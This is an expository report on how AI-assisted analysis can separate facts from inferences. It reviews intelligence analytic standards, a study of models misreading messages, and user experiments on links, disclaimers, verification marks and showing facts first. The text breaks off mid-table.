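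ODNI covers the quality of sources in its first standard and the likelihood of judgements in its second. Its likelihood scale has seven bands, such as "unlikely" for 20–45% and "likely" for 55–80%. Analysts may also say how confident they are in the basis for a judgement, but they must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst could write that spring prices are likely to be higher, then add in a separate sentence that she has low confidence in this because it rests on twelve sales.

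Under the directive's sixth standard, a report should present its main analytic message up front, and that message will usually be a judgement. P2, a data analyst in the 2026 interview study, asked for facts to be clearly distinguished from inferences and shown first. The directive supports the distinction but does not require that order.

According to War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition*, the Defense Intelligence Agency has a stricter policy on guesses about intention. It has its analysts assess events, actions or behaviours instead of mental states or beliefs. An assistant that followed this policy could report that Maya's account removed two rows, but not assess what she intended.

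### How well do analysts follow it?

The directive requires every agency to review its own reports against the standards. Thomas Fingar, who supervised the writing of the standards, claimed that data on thousands of reports showed the agencies "getting better". Marcoci and colleagues point out that it isn't clear in what sense they were getting better. A rising average over all the standards wouldn't show whether analysts had improved at separating facts from judgements.

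The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023) found that three military intelligence centres and US Cyber Command had all failed to train newly hired analysts on the standards during the pandemic. Cyber Command had also not held a review board since March 2020. These lapses are evidence of a risk that reports mix facts with judgements, but they don't show how often this happens, because untrained analysts may still separate the two out of habit.

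Even trained reviewers may disagree about whether a report has properly separated facts from inferences. Marcoci and colleagues gave 41 postgraduate students a slightly simplified version of the rating scale that ODNI's reviewers use, and had three of them score each of 27 reports on made-up intelligence problems. Agreement on the total score was 0.294, on a measure where 1 is perfect. In a second experiment, another 36 students first practised for 45 minutes by scoring a report in small groups, and their agreement was 0.612. Both estimates are very uncertain, with confidence intervals that extend below zero.

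The practice seemed to help with only some of the criteria. Students agreed more about how well a report expressed uncertainty, considered alternatives, dealt with implications and used visual material. Their agreement about how well it separated information from judgement did not improve.

High scores may not be good evidence that a report separates information from assumptions properly, either. In *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, van Gelder (2019) reports that after another study of the same scale, raters told his research group at the University of Melbourne that it seemed to encourage box-ticking. To judge the separation, a rater has to work out what the assumptions are, which is hard. A tired rater may just look for signs that the writer has made some distinction, and award more points the more of these she finds.

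The same thing could happen in a notebook if the assistant labeled every sentence "fact" or "inferred". A reviewer might approve the note because it had labels, without checking whether they were right.

### Support offered and support felt

In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models keep to what their evidence shows. Eighty adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts or behaviour donated their private Instagram messages and filled in eight questionnaires. Ten models then read each person's messages from the month the questionnaires covered and predicted that person's answers. The researchers used models they could run on their own secure computers, such as gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6-27B.

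The models did best on things that happen in messages. This table shows how closely predicted and reported scores correlated with the best of four ways of finding and organising the evidence (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship):

| What the questionnaire measured | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Communication about mental health | 0.38 |
| Discrimination on social media | 0.31 |
| Bad experiences with peers | 0.27 |
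| Sense of belonging | 0.05 |
| Social support | −0.22 |

Even the best of these is modest. The models tended to give higher support scores to people who reported less support. Ding and colleagues suggest one explanation, that people who need more help may receive more supportive messages.

To see how the errors arose, the researchers analysed 204 reasoning traces, the text a model writes as it works towards an answer. In one trace, the model described friends listening and offering practical help as direct evidence and predicted a support score of 3.8, but the participant had reported 0. In another, a model predicted the maximum belonging score of 7 from affectionate emojis and shared activities, but the participant had reported 2. The models had treated support that friends offered as support that the participant felt.

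Missing evidence caused the opposite error when one model treated "not established" as "no". It found no signs that social media made a participant anxious or was hard to give up, so it scored all three questions zero. The participant's own scores averaged 3.33.

Some mistakes were about the visible events themselves. One model combined a participant's references to suicide with her replies to friends who had confided in her, and predicted 3.5 for communication about mental health where she had reported 0. The equivalent in a notebook would be attributing someone else's deletion to Maya.

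These failures are limited evidence about models in general. The researchers deliberately drew half of the traces from predictions with larger errors, so the traces show how models go wrong but don't measure how often. The task also required a score for every question, so a model had to produce a number even when it had identified a gap in the evidence. The questionnaires are also an imperfect answer key. Ding and colleagues describe the support questionnaire as covering supportive interactions received from friends or followers, so a participant who scored 0 may have felt unsupported, or may have forgotten some messages or not counted them as help.

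A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes about who said what, but neither a stronger model nor better searching could find a feeling that nobody wrote down. When the researchers searched with phrases typical of everyday chat instead of the questionnaire's wording, predictions improved for most measures but got slightly worse for support.

Overall accuracy can hide all this. For the tendency to compare oneself with others, predicted scores were on average 83% of the way to a perfect match, but their correlation with the reported scores was −0.14. A model can get close to most people's scores by predicting a middling score for everyone, without distinguishing between them.

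Ding and colleagues propose that systems separate what they observed, what they inferred and what they couldn't establish. For example, when assessing whether a person feels supported, a system would report that friends offered help in several conversations. It would then say that one possible interpretation is that the person felt supported, and add that the messages don't show whether the person found the help adequate. The researchers haven't tested this design.

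### Can a model label the sentences afterwards?

The same study has more encouraging evidence about a different task. To analyse the traces, the researchers sorted each sentence by what it did, using written rules to separate the categories. A sentence reporting that some messages were sent after midnight was coded as locating evidence. A sentence concluding that late-night messaging was common was coded as interpretation, with an extra code for an inference about behaviour. A sentence concluding that the participant felt distressed about sleep was given a code for an inference about feelings.

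Two people independently coded 6,658 sentences. Their agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.865 for the main codes and 0.753 for the extra ones. This suggests that people can apply such rules fairly consistently, but they had more trouble with the extra codes, which include inferring somebody's behaviour or feelings.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, then labelled the other 164 traces, and a person checked and corrected every label. The model's first labels agreed with the corrected ones at 0.91. This figure probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the person started from its labels and may have left doubtful ones unchanged. Many of the codes, such as the one for restating the task, were also easier than the one that matters here.

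Still, a model may be better at using explicit rules to label finished sentences as fact or inference than at keeping the two separate while it reasons towards an answer. If so, a workspace should use one step to write the note and another to label it.

### Building the split into a workspace

A labelling step for the house-sales note could work like this:

1. **Extract single claims.** The system splits "Maya dropped these rows as outliers" into a claim about who removed the rows and a claim about her reason.
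2. **Link each claim to its evidence.** The first claim gets a link to the edit history, and the medians get links to the cell that computed them and to the filter that removed the rows.
3. **Test the support.** For numbers, ordinary software can rerun the code and compare the results. For claims in words, a model has to judge whether the linked passage supports them.
4. **Label the rest.** A claim that passes counts as recorded or computed. The others count as inferred, with a line on what is missing where an argument depends on it.

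The second step resembles *SMARTBOOK* (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023), an earlier tool for intelligence analysts that drafts situation reports from news articles and links each claim to its source and the surrounding text. When an expert analyst edited the drafts, they removed less than 2.5% of the generated text and spent most of their effort adding evidence. Such links show where a claim came from, but they don't make a source like the estate agent's leaflet any more reliable.

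Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, go further by putting a structured record between the evidence and the text. Their system is for workers who hand over an unfinished task. It converts the computer's log and the outgoing worker's written report into typed facts, which are entries in a fixed format, and records where each one came from. It then matches the two sets, flags contradictions and removes outdated entries. A language model then writes the handover report and must keep to the reconciled entries.

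In the notebook, the entry for the deletion might have "2" under rows removed, "Maya's account" under author and nothing under reason. A model writing from this entry is less likely to supply its own reason, and it can list the reason under "not established" in the note.

Bishop and colleagues tried the system on 13 unfinished tasks from a laboratory exercise. It produced substantially less misinformation than a language model that wrote freely from the same log and report, and the researchers estimated that its reports were about as useful. Nobody had to resume a task from these reports, so the benefit to a reader remains an estimate. The workers' own reports also contained a good deal of advice on strategy, which the measures of task state did not count. A notebook that kept only typed facts could lose similar advice, such as a colleague's tip about which column not to trust.

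Each step can introduce errors. If the system fails to split the sentence about Maya, the edit history will seem to confirm the whole sentence. Links can also mislead, because a linked passage may be on the right topic without supporting the claim. For example, a link from "Timing drives price" to the cell with the medians would look convincing, but the medians don't show what caused the difference.

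### When the labels are wrong

No checker will get every label right. An agreement figure such as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.91 isn't enough for a reader to judge how far to trust a label, because that also depends on what is in the notebook.

Suppose a checker wrongly labels 10% of inferences as facts and 5% of facts as inferences. These rates are made up for illustration. Here is what it does to 100 statements in two different notebooks:

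| | Mostly calculations | Mostly interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Actual facts / inferences | 80 / 20 | 40 / 60 |
| Facts labelled "fact" | 76 | 38 |
| Inferences labelled "fact" | 2 | 6 |
| Share of "fact" labels that are wrong | 3% | 14% |

In general, with F facts, I inferences, a share a of facts that lose their label and a share m of inferences that slip through:

share of "fact" labels that are wrong = Im / (Im + F(1 − a))

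The checker performs equally well in both notebooks, but its "fact" label is about five times as likely to be wrong in the second, where readers need it most. Inferences wrongly labeled "fact" are also more misleading than they were without a label, because the label makes an unsupported claim look verified.

Real errors won't be spread evenly either. A checker is most likely to miss an inference that is close to good evidence, such as "Timing drives price". If the same model writes and checks the note, it may accept the same faulty reasoning again.

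A team could set a stricter rule and count a statement as fact only if software has recomputed it or found it word for word in the record. Suppose this cut the share of inferences mislabeled as facts from 10% to 2%, but also mislabeled a quarter of the facts as inferences. In the notebook that is mostly interpretation, about 4% of the "fact" labels would then be wrong, down from 14%, but 10 of the 40 facts would be labeled "inferred". Readers who keep finding plain facts under that label may start to ignore it, if it ever influenced what they accepted.

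## Does marking inferred content reduce over-reliance?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. A direct test would give people an AI-written analysis with or without labels for facts and inferences, then count the wrong statements they accepted and the right ones they rejected. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) notes that few user studies have compared how well even familiar aids, such as source links, help people judge whether an AI output is true.

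The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from experiments on other things designers add to AI answers, including links, explanations, highlights, warnings and "verified" marks. Links to accurate sources have the best results so far. In one large experiment, they reduced over-reliance with no sign of more under-reliance. Most of the other additions either made people rely on the AI less in general or were tested in studies that didn't measure both over-reliance and under-reliance.

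### Source links and explanations

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 US adults eight hard questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers appeared alone, and others came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to web pages, or both.

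We can work out both error rates from the published results and estimate how people would have scored with a better AI if those rates had stayed the same.

| | Answer alone | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance rate | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Under-reliance rate | 32.8% | 21.8% | 26.6% | 20.1% |
| Participants' accuracy, with the AI right 50% of the time | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
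| Estimated accuracy, with the AI right 90% of the time | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links made them agree with wrong answers less often. People also agreed with right answers more often when there were links, but that increase could be due to chance.

Links alone gave the best accuracy in the experiment, but by this estimate, links with an explanation would do better once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. Above that, adding the explanation would help more when the AI was right than it would hurt when the AI was wrong. The estimate is rough, because people would probably follow a better AI more often. Someone who accepted every answer from an AI that is right 90% of the time would score 90%.

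The over-reliance rates are high partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got right. As a result, Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones.

Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a link, and people opened one in only about a quarter of the cases where they had any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they had links but didn't open them and 19.5% when there were no links. Taken at face value, the cases where someone opened a link account for a little over half of the improvement when Theta was wrong. But people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

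Both links and explanations made wrong answers look better supported. Participants rated the justification for a wrong answer at 2.81 out of 7 when the answer came alone, 3.90 with links and 5.51 with an explanation. An explanation also reduced the share who would have asked a follow-up question about a wrong answer from 65.3% to 27.6%.

All the links led to real and relevant pages, and most of the information on them was accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that in practice, AI search tools often cite pages that don't support the claim and sometimes invent sources. Bad links might make an answer look more trustworthy without helping anyone check it.

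In the shop's notebook, a link from the 6.3% return rate to the cell that calculated it would work much like the links in this experiment, because readers could open it and check the figure. There is no page or cell they could check the sentence about the supplier against.

### Contradictions that readers can see

Three of the twelve explanations for Theta's wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, make the share about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't.

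The contradictions in Kim and colleagues' experiment occurred naturally on three questions, so those questions may have been easier to get right for other reasons. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions also make people reject right answers. About 70% of people agreed with the wrong answer despite the contradictions, even though the explanations were under 180 words long and required no special knowledge.

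Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. This could work well in the notebook on house sales. If one cell gave the autumn median as £290,000 and another as £325,000, highlighting both would lead a reader to the two sales that somebody had removed. But the software would not flag the shop's supplier story, because it is consistent with everything else in the notebook.

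### Highlights and disclaimers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people more careful with advice from GPT-4o. They gave 400 online participants two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and two photographs of jars in which to estimate the number of beans. Participants answered each question, saw advice that could be good or bad, and then answered again. About a hundred people saw each version of the advice:

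- **Plain advice:** a recommended answer with reasons.
- **Disclaimer:** the same advice, with a reminder to verify it because the AI may not know the full context.
- **Highlighting:** the same advice, with uncertain words in colour. Red meant that the model had given the word a probability below about 37%, and pink a probability below about 61%.
- **Implicit answer:** advice that argued for an answer without stating it.

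The results for the logic questions cover only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. Following wrong advice counts as over-reliance in these results, even if the first answer was also wrong.

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Rejected right advice | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |
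| How much more often people followed right advice than wrong | 10 points | 27 points | 14 points | 21 points |

Highlighting and implicit answers reliably reduced over-reliance. People who saw them also rejected correct advice more often, though those increases could be due to chance. The disclaimer did best overall and was the only device that reliably raised the ratio of following correct advice to following wrong advice (p = .04).

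I wouldn't rely much on the disclaimer's success, because the evidence is two logic questions and one p-value just under the usual cut-off, among several comparisons. Final accuracy on the logic questions didn't differ reliably between the groups, and none of the devices improved the ratio for the bean jars.

A disclaimer could help people tell right advice from wrong even when every piece of advice carried the same one, possibly because a logic question contains everything a person needs to check the advice. A reminder to check is less useful for estimating the number of beans in a photograph, because nobody can count the hidden ones. If this explanation is right, a disclaimer would help the shop's colleague with the return rate, which she can recalculate, but not with the supplier claim.

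Highlighting has a different weakness because its colours show the model's uncertainty about the next word, which can be high even when its uncertainty about the claim is low. For example, the model might split its probability between "caused" and "drove" while giving almost none to any sentence that casts doubt on the supplier story. Participants, who did not know how the system had chosen the colours, rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow highlighted advice than after right ones. Bo and colleagues cite an earlier study of information search in which highlighting did reduce over-reliance, so the effect probably depends on the task and on what the system highlights.

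An "inferred" label would mark a kind of claim rather than an improbable word, so these results may not apply to it. Disclaimers are a closer comparison because, like them, a label on every inference doesn't show which inferences are wrong.

The wider evidence on disclaimers is discouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one, by Kıyak and colleagues, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, by Spearing and colleagues, source-focused measures made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of specific false information.

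More specific warnings may work better. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, also covered in the review, people became better at catching errors after reading descriptions of where an AI tends to fail. An "inferred" label could work similarly if readers knew that the assistant is usually right about calculations and often wrong about causes. However, Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared how carefully people check different kinds of content. We therefore don't know whether people would check a causal claim more carefully than a calculation, even if they could easily tell the two apart.

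### Verification marks

Some tools automatically check an AI's claims and show the result as a colour or a count. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, tested one with 26 creative professionals, who developed climate stories with an AI assistant that drew on 162 documents. The assistant's answers contained quotations with numbered citations. In one version, software also compared each quotation with its source and underlined it in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial match or red for a weak one. Clicking a quotation opened the source at that passage. Participants used this version and a plain one for 20 minutes each.

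The evidence that people checked more with the underlines is weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports more hovering over citations and more source views. Hovers rose from 3.5 to 21.4 per person, but 525 of the 555 hovers were on the underlines, which the plain version didn't have. People hovered over the numbered citations about 1.2 times each, less than with the plain version. They viewed 2.6 sources on average instead of 1.8, but this difference could be due to chance. Only views of less than 30 seconds clearly increased, from 0.35 to 1.31 per person. A short view may be enough when the link goes straight to the right sentence.

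The colours directed people's attention. Participants who hovered over both kinds of mark hovered 3.2 times per low-confidence underline and 0.9 times per green one. The warnings were also usually right. Of 1,340 quotations, 84 had a yellow or red underline, and the researchers confirmed that 79 of these were wrong. The assistant had made up 37 of them, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased 6. The researchers don't report a similar review of the green quotations, so the number of errors the software missed is unknown.

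Trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7 with the underlines. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether participants put fewer false quotations into their stories, so the study can't show whether people relied on the assistant more appropriately. The version with underlines also had the direct links and a map of how the documents were connected, so it is hard to attribute the increase in trust to the colours alone.

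Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect when they asked people directly what they believed. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, 81 people each read three short passages, on silk, matcha and quantum computing. Some passages were accurate, and others contained made-up details such as a "Hua Dynasty". Each passage had no label, a "Made with AI" banner, or a sidebar that listed sources and showed how many of the passage's claims had been verified, such as 5 out of 5. Participants rated how factual each passage was on a scale from 0 to 10.

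| | No label | "Made with AI" banner | Sidebar with verified claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate passages | 5.78 | 6.70 | 8.08 |
| Invented passages | 6.28 | 5.04 | 3.93 |

Without a label, people couldn't tell the accurate passages from the invented ones. With the sidebar, they rated the accurate ones about 4 points higher. But because the researchers had set the sidebar by hand so that it was always right, a participant could have rated every passage sensibly from the sidebar alone. The experiment therefore shows that people believe verification marks, which is useful if the marks are right and harmful if they are wrong. It also measured belief instead of reliance. The only invented passage shown with the sidebar was about matcha, so the topic may have affected the result.

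The automatic system that would replace the hand-set sidebar isn't accurate enough yet. It splits a text into claims, runs a web search for each claim and gives each search result a weight:

weight = reputation of the website × (share of the claim's keywords found in the result)³

Cubing the share of keywords matched penalises loose matches, so a result with half of the keywords gets only an eighth of the full weight. But the keywords are the claim's capitalised words, apart from common sentence openings, so a page that debunks the claim can count in its favour as much as a page that supports it. The system also generates five answers to the same question and lowers the score if they contradict each other.

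Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 200 AI answers, of which 41 were false. The AUROC was 0.47 for the search evidence alone, 0.60 for the contradiction check alone, and 0.535 for the combined score, where 0.5 is chance. The contradiction check misses false answers that the model repeats every time, and the web search can make a popular misconception look well supported. Zhang and colleagues call the result with the perfect sidebar an upper bound on how well the display could work.

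### Answers split into parts

*Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) describes the design closest to a workspace that separates facts from inferences. Its tool breaks an AI's reasoning about a report into parts, including assumptions, perspectives, inferences and implications. The user can edit each part before the AI writes the next. For each claim, the tool finds related passages in the report and sorts them on a five-level scale from strong support to strong contradiction. It switches a claim off by default if the report contradicts it or offers too little support, and the AI uses only the claims that are switched on to write the next part.

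This could have prevented the shop's faulty forecast. If the supplier claim had started switched off because nothing supported it, the assistant would have left it out of the forecast unless the colleague switched it on. She might have had a good reason to do so. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a student switches an assumption back on despite contrary evidence in a labour-market report, because he thinks the assumption fits his situation.

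In a test of *Criticality*, 13 participants made one decision with it and another with ChatGPT 5 Pro. Raters who didn't know which tool had been used gave higher scores to the written reasons for decisions made with *Criticality*. This is encouraging, but well-written reasons can rest on a false claim, and the published findings don't include either error rate. The tools also differed in many ways besides the separation of evidence from inference. *Criticality* uses a language model to classify the evidence, and it shows red, yellow and green icons for qualities such as accuracy and logic. If the model misjudges a claim, the icons will make the mistake look as if it has passed a quality check.

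*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious approach, a tool for food scientists who ask an AI about links between foods, chemicals and diseases. The tool connects the names in an answer to a map of relationships drawn from research papers and lets readers open the sentence that a relationship came from, but it does not certify that the answer is right.

Six people with food-science experience tried it. One checked a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, a chemical found in turmeric, and learned that researchers in the original experiment had injected it into them. Another noticed that the answer mentioned honey but the map didn't, which meant the retrieved evidence did not support that part of the answer.

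These cases show that access to the original sentence can expose errors that a plain citation would hide, but not how often it does. Lee and colleagues write that their studies do not establish that over-reliance fell. In a preparatory study with five students and a simpler design, some participants accepted an answer after checking only a few rows of evidence. One trusted the table because "that's all we have to believe".

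### How a label can fail

Readers may stop noticing a label that appears everywhere. Bo and colleagues raise this concern about their own disclaimer, which participants saw only four times. An "inferred" label could appear on 60 of a notebook's 100 statements. The coloured underlines had an advantage because only about 6% of the quotations were underlined in yellow or red. A team could keep its labels rare by marking only the inferences that a forecast or recommendation depends on.

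A citation can also reassure people who never open it. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment wrote that the mere presence of links made Theta's answers more credible. Designers can respond by making the evidence quicker to reach. Xu and colleagues opened the source at the exact passage, and Lee and colleagues showed the original sentence. Neither group has shown that this leads people to accept fewer errors, but it at least lets readers learn more from a brief look.

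Labels can also affect how readers judge unlabeled text. The implied truth effect, studied with warnings on false news headlines, is the tendency to find headlines without a warning more believable because others have one. The same could happen in a notebook, but none of the experiments on AI answers described here measured it.

Readers can be justified in trusting unmarked statements somewhat more. Suppose 20 of 100 statements are wrong, and a checker puts warnings on 15 statements.

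| | Warnings mostly on errors | Warnings at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong / right statements with a warning | 10 / 5 | 3 / 12 |
| Wrong / right statements without a warning | 10 / 75 | 17 / 68 |
| Share of unmarked statements that are wrong | 12% | 20% |

With the better checker, the error rate among unmarked statements falls from 20% to 12%, so a reader should trust them a little more than before, but not treat them as verified. With random warnings, the error rate stays the same, so she shouldn't trust them any more than before.

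The remedy is to distinguish statements that passed a check from those nobody checked. The system Xu and colleagues tested underlined only quotations, not the assistant's own sentences, so the colours didn't show whether a conclusion drawn from a green quotation was sound.

A wrong "fact" label is probably the worst failure, because it gives the reader a reason not to check. In the earlier example of an imperfect checker, 3% of the "fact" labels were wrong in one notebook and 14% in the other. The shop's break-even point is about 7%, so skipping the check makes sense only in the first notebook, but the label looks the same in both.

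Some evidence suggests that false marks would mislead people. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, a high-confidence label on wrong advice made people more likely to give up a right answer. People who saw the verification sidebar rated accurate passages 8.08, compared with 5.78 when there was no label. If a false passage with the same "verified" sidebar got a similar increase in its rating, the display would be worse than having none. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested this, but they name such false marks as a priority for future research.

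One way to reduce the harm is to state what was checked instead of labeling the claim as certain. Lee and colleagues deliberately avoided using a single overall mark of certainty because their system had no reliable way to combine its different signals. For instance, a close match between a name in the question and a name in the database doesn't mean the answer is correct. For the house-sales note, "recalculated from 10 of the 12 sales" would be a better label than "fact" because it confirms the calculation and gives the reader a reason to ask about the other two sales.

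### Cheaper checks and better-looking answers

We can compare these devices by how they change the terms of the earlier formula, in which checking is worthwhile when q × d × L > C. Here q is the chance of an error, d is the chance that a check fixes it, L is the loss if the error stays, and C is the effort of checking.

A direct link to the right cell or passage lowers C. If it cut the shop's check from 20 minutes to 2, checking would be worthwhile for any statement with more than about a 0.7% chance of being wrong, down from 7%. The colleague would then have good reason to check even claims she mostly trusts. But the link has to lead to something that could settle the claim, or it will only make the sentence look better supported.

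An "inferred" label only raises the reader's estimate of q. To make the check more likely to succeed, the label would have to specify what is missing, as in "Inferred: nobody has checked whether the returns policy changed."

Stating gaps this openly has a little support. Blanchard and colleagues include a study by Kaate and colleagues in which an AI playing a typical customer made up an answer to a question its data couldn't answer. Blanchard and colleagues' list of cues that have changed people's behaviour includes explicit statements that no source data exist, but they doubt that a company's chatbot would make such statements unprompted. A team that sets up its own notebook assistant can require it to make them.

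Showing contradictions can raise both q and d, because the reader sees that something is wrong and where to look. A general disclaimer at most raises q, and by the same amount for every statement. Coloured marks and counts make checking easier if they link to the evidence behind them. Otherwise, the reader has to trust a second system instead of the first.

Explanations balance the two error rates worse than any other device that researchers have tested on both, at least when the AI is often wrong. They can help if they state an assumption that the reader can look up, as some AI analyses did in Gu and colleagues' study of 22 analysts.

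## Does it help to show the facts first?

Showing the facts first seems to help most when readers form their own view before they see the AI's, and have enough time and knowledge to reach a good one. There is much less evidence that simply placing the facts higher on the page helps. In the shop's note, the assistant gave the return rate before it blamed the supplier, and the colleague accepted both sentences.

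"Facts first" can mean at least three designs:

- Page order: the facts stand above the inference, and the reader can see both.
- Delay: the reader sees the facts, but the inference stays hidden until she asks for it or some time passes.
- Own view first: the reader writes down what she thinks the facts show before the inference appears.

The analyst who asked for facts first in the IntentLint interviews seems to have had page order in mind.

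The argument for all of these designs has three premises:

1. What people see first pulls their later judgement towards it.
2. People who see the facts first form a view of their own.
3. That view helps them notice when the AI's inference is wrong.

A reader who sees the facts first may still not form her own view before reading the inferences. Delaying the inferences gives her time to form one, but only asking for her view ensures that she does.

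### Does the first thing people see count most?

Anchoring is the pull of the first figure or opinion seen on later judgement. An analyst who has just read a colleague's forecast of 9% returns will probably forecast a higher rate than if the colleague had written 5%. Researchers often measure the pull of an AI's advice like this:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

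If an analyst first estimates 20, sees advice of 40 and settles on 30, they have given the advice a weight of 0.5. In a pathology task, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found an average weight of 0.51, and the advice had a stronger influence under time pressure. Averaging is a sensible way to combine two equally good estimates, so a weight of 0.5 isn't a mistake in itself. But participants who had already made their own assessment still moved towards the advice, whether it would improve that assessment or make it worse.

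Early information doesn't always count most, either. The best-known account of order effects is the belief-adjustment model that the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, explain that people in this model anchor on what they currently believe and adjust it with each new piece of information. The stronger the current belief, the more the same opposing evidence lowers it. In simplified form, with beliefs and strengths between 0 and 1:

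- after supporting evidence, new belief = old belief + (1 − old belief) × strength
- after opposing evidence, new belief = old belief − old belief × strength

Suppose the shop's colleague starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that the supplier caused the returns. She learns that the rise began in the month the supplier changed, which supports the idea. She also learns that damaged goods make up no larger a share of returns than before, which counts against it. Each fact has a strength of 0.4.

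| Order of the two facts | Start | After one fact | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting, then opposing | 50% | 70% | 42% |
| Opposing, then supporting | 50% | 30% | 58% |

She has the same facts both times but ends up on opposite sides of 50%, because the last fact has more influence. This is called a recency effect. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found it in experiments with conflicting evidence, even after participants had been trained for the task. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) explains that the model predicts no effect of order when all the evidence points the same way. If the colleague learned two supporting facts with strengths of 0.2 and 0.4, she would end up at 76% in either order.

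These predictions don't clearly support putting the facts first. Putting the AI's inference last could give it more influence if the facts conflict with it, and the order shouldn't matter if the facts all seem to fit it, as they did in the shop. But an AI's conclusion isn't quite the same as a piece of evidence, and the recency prediction mainly applies to people who update their opinion after every item. Hogarth and Einhorn expected the first item to count for more when people judge once, at the end of a short series of simple items. Someone skimming a notebook could be updating as they go or judging once at the end.

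A more recent experiment also gives little reason to expect much from presentation alone. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with help from an AI model. Some also saw a language model's analysis, either in sequence or all at once. Neither version significantly changed their accuracy or their reliance on AI compared with no analysis. The experiment didn't separate facts from inferences, so it is only indirect evidence about whether to show facts first.

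### Do readers form a view of their own?

People can have all the facts and still make little use of them if a chatbot is available. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to imagine they sat on a city council. In the scenario, a company had contaminated the city's water and offered to deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants wrote an essay defending their decision on the offer, using seven documents that included a leaked cost estimate, a government brochure on the chemical and a campaign group's pamphlet.

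Everyone could read the documents from the start, but people differed in when they could use a chatbot built on GPT-4o that had the same documents. Some had it only for the first third of the time, some throughout, some only for the last third and some not at all. They had either 30 minutes or 10, which most people in pilots found too short. The essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on how trustworthy the sources were, and lost points for errors such as fabrications.

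| Average essay score | Chatbot in first third | Throughout | In last third | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

People given 10 minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start, while those given 30 minutes scored higher if they began alone. The reversal is statistically reliable, but none of the differences among the 30-minute groups is reliable on its own, so the advantage of starting alone is less certain than the harm of getting the chatbot too late.

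Other measures suggest the people who began alone did more of their own thinking. When they had 30 minutes instead of 10, their essays contained about two more arguments that hadn't come up in any chatbot reply. For people with the chatbot from the start, the extra 20 minutes added almost none (0.28 with early access and 0.07 with continuous access). After 30 minutes, people without a chatbot could summarise about three of the seven documents from memory, compared with two for people who had one throughout.

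The chatbot was still useful to people who had thought first. Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot in the last third of that time wrote less one-sided essays than those who never had it, and included about as many arguments. Eight people who had written only arguments against the company's offer later added some in favour.

This result supports the second premise for delay, provided that people have time. It is also evidence against relying on page order, because having the documents on the screen wasn't enough to make people with a chatbot absorb them. The experiment doesn't test whether people catch errors, since Zhi and colleagues never found the chatbot misreporting a document in their own tests.

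### Does that view help them catch a wrong inference?

The best-known test of this is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which studied cognitive forcing, or designs that make people think before they can accept the AI's answer. The 199 participants on Mechanical Turk looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

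Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or give their own answer first and then revise it. The table pools these three forcing designs because Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
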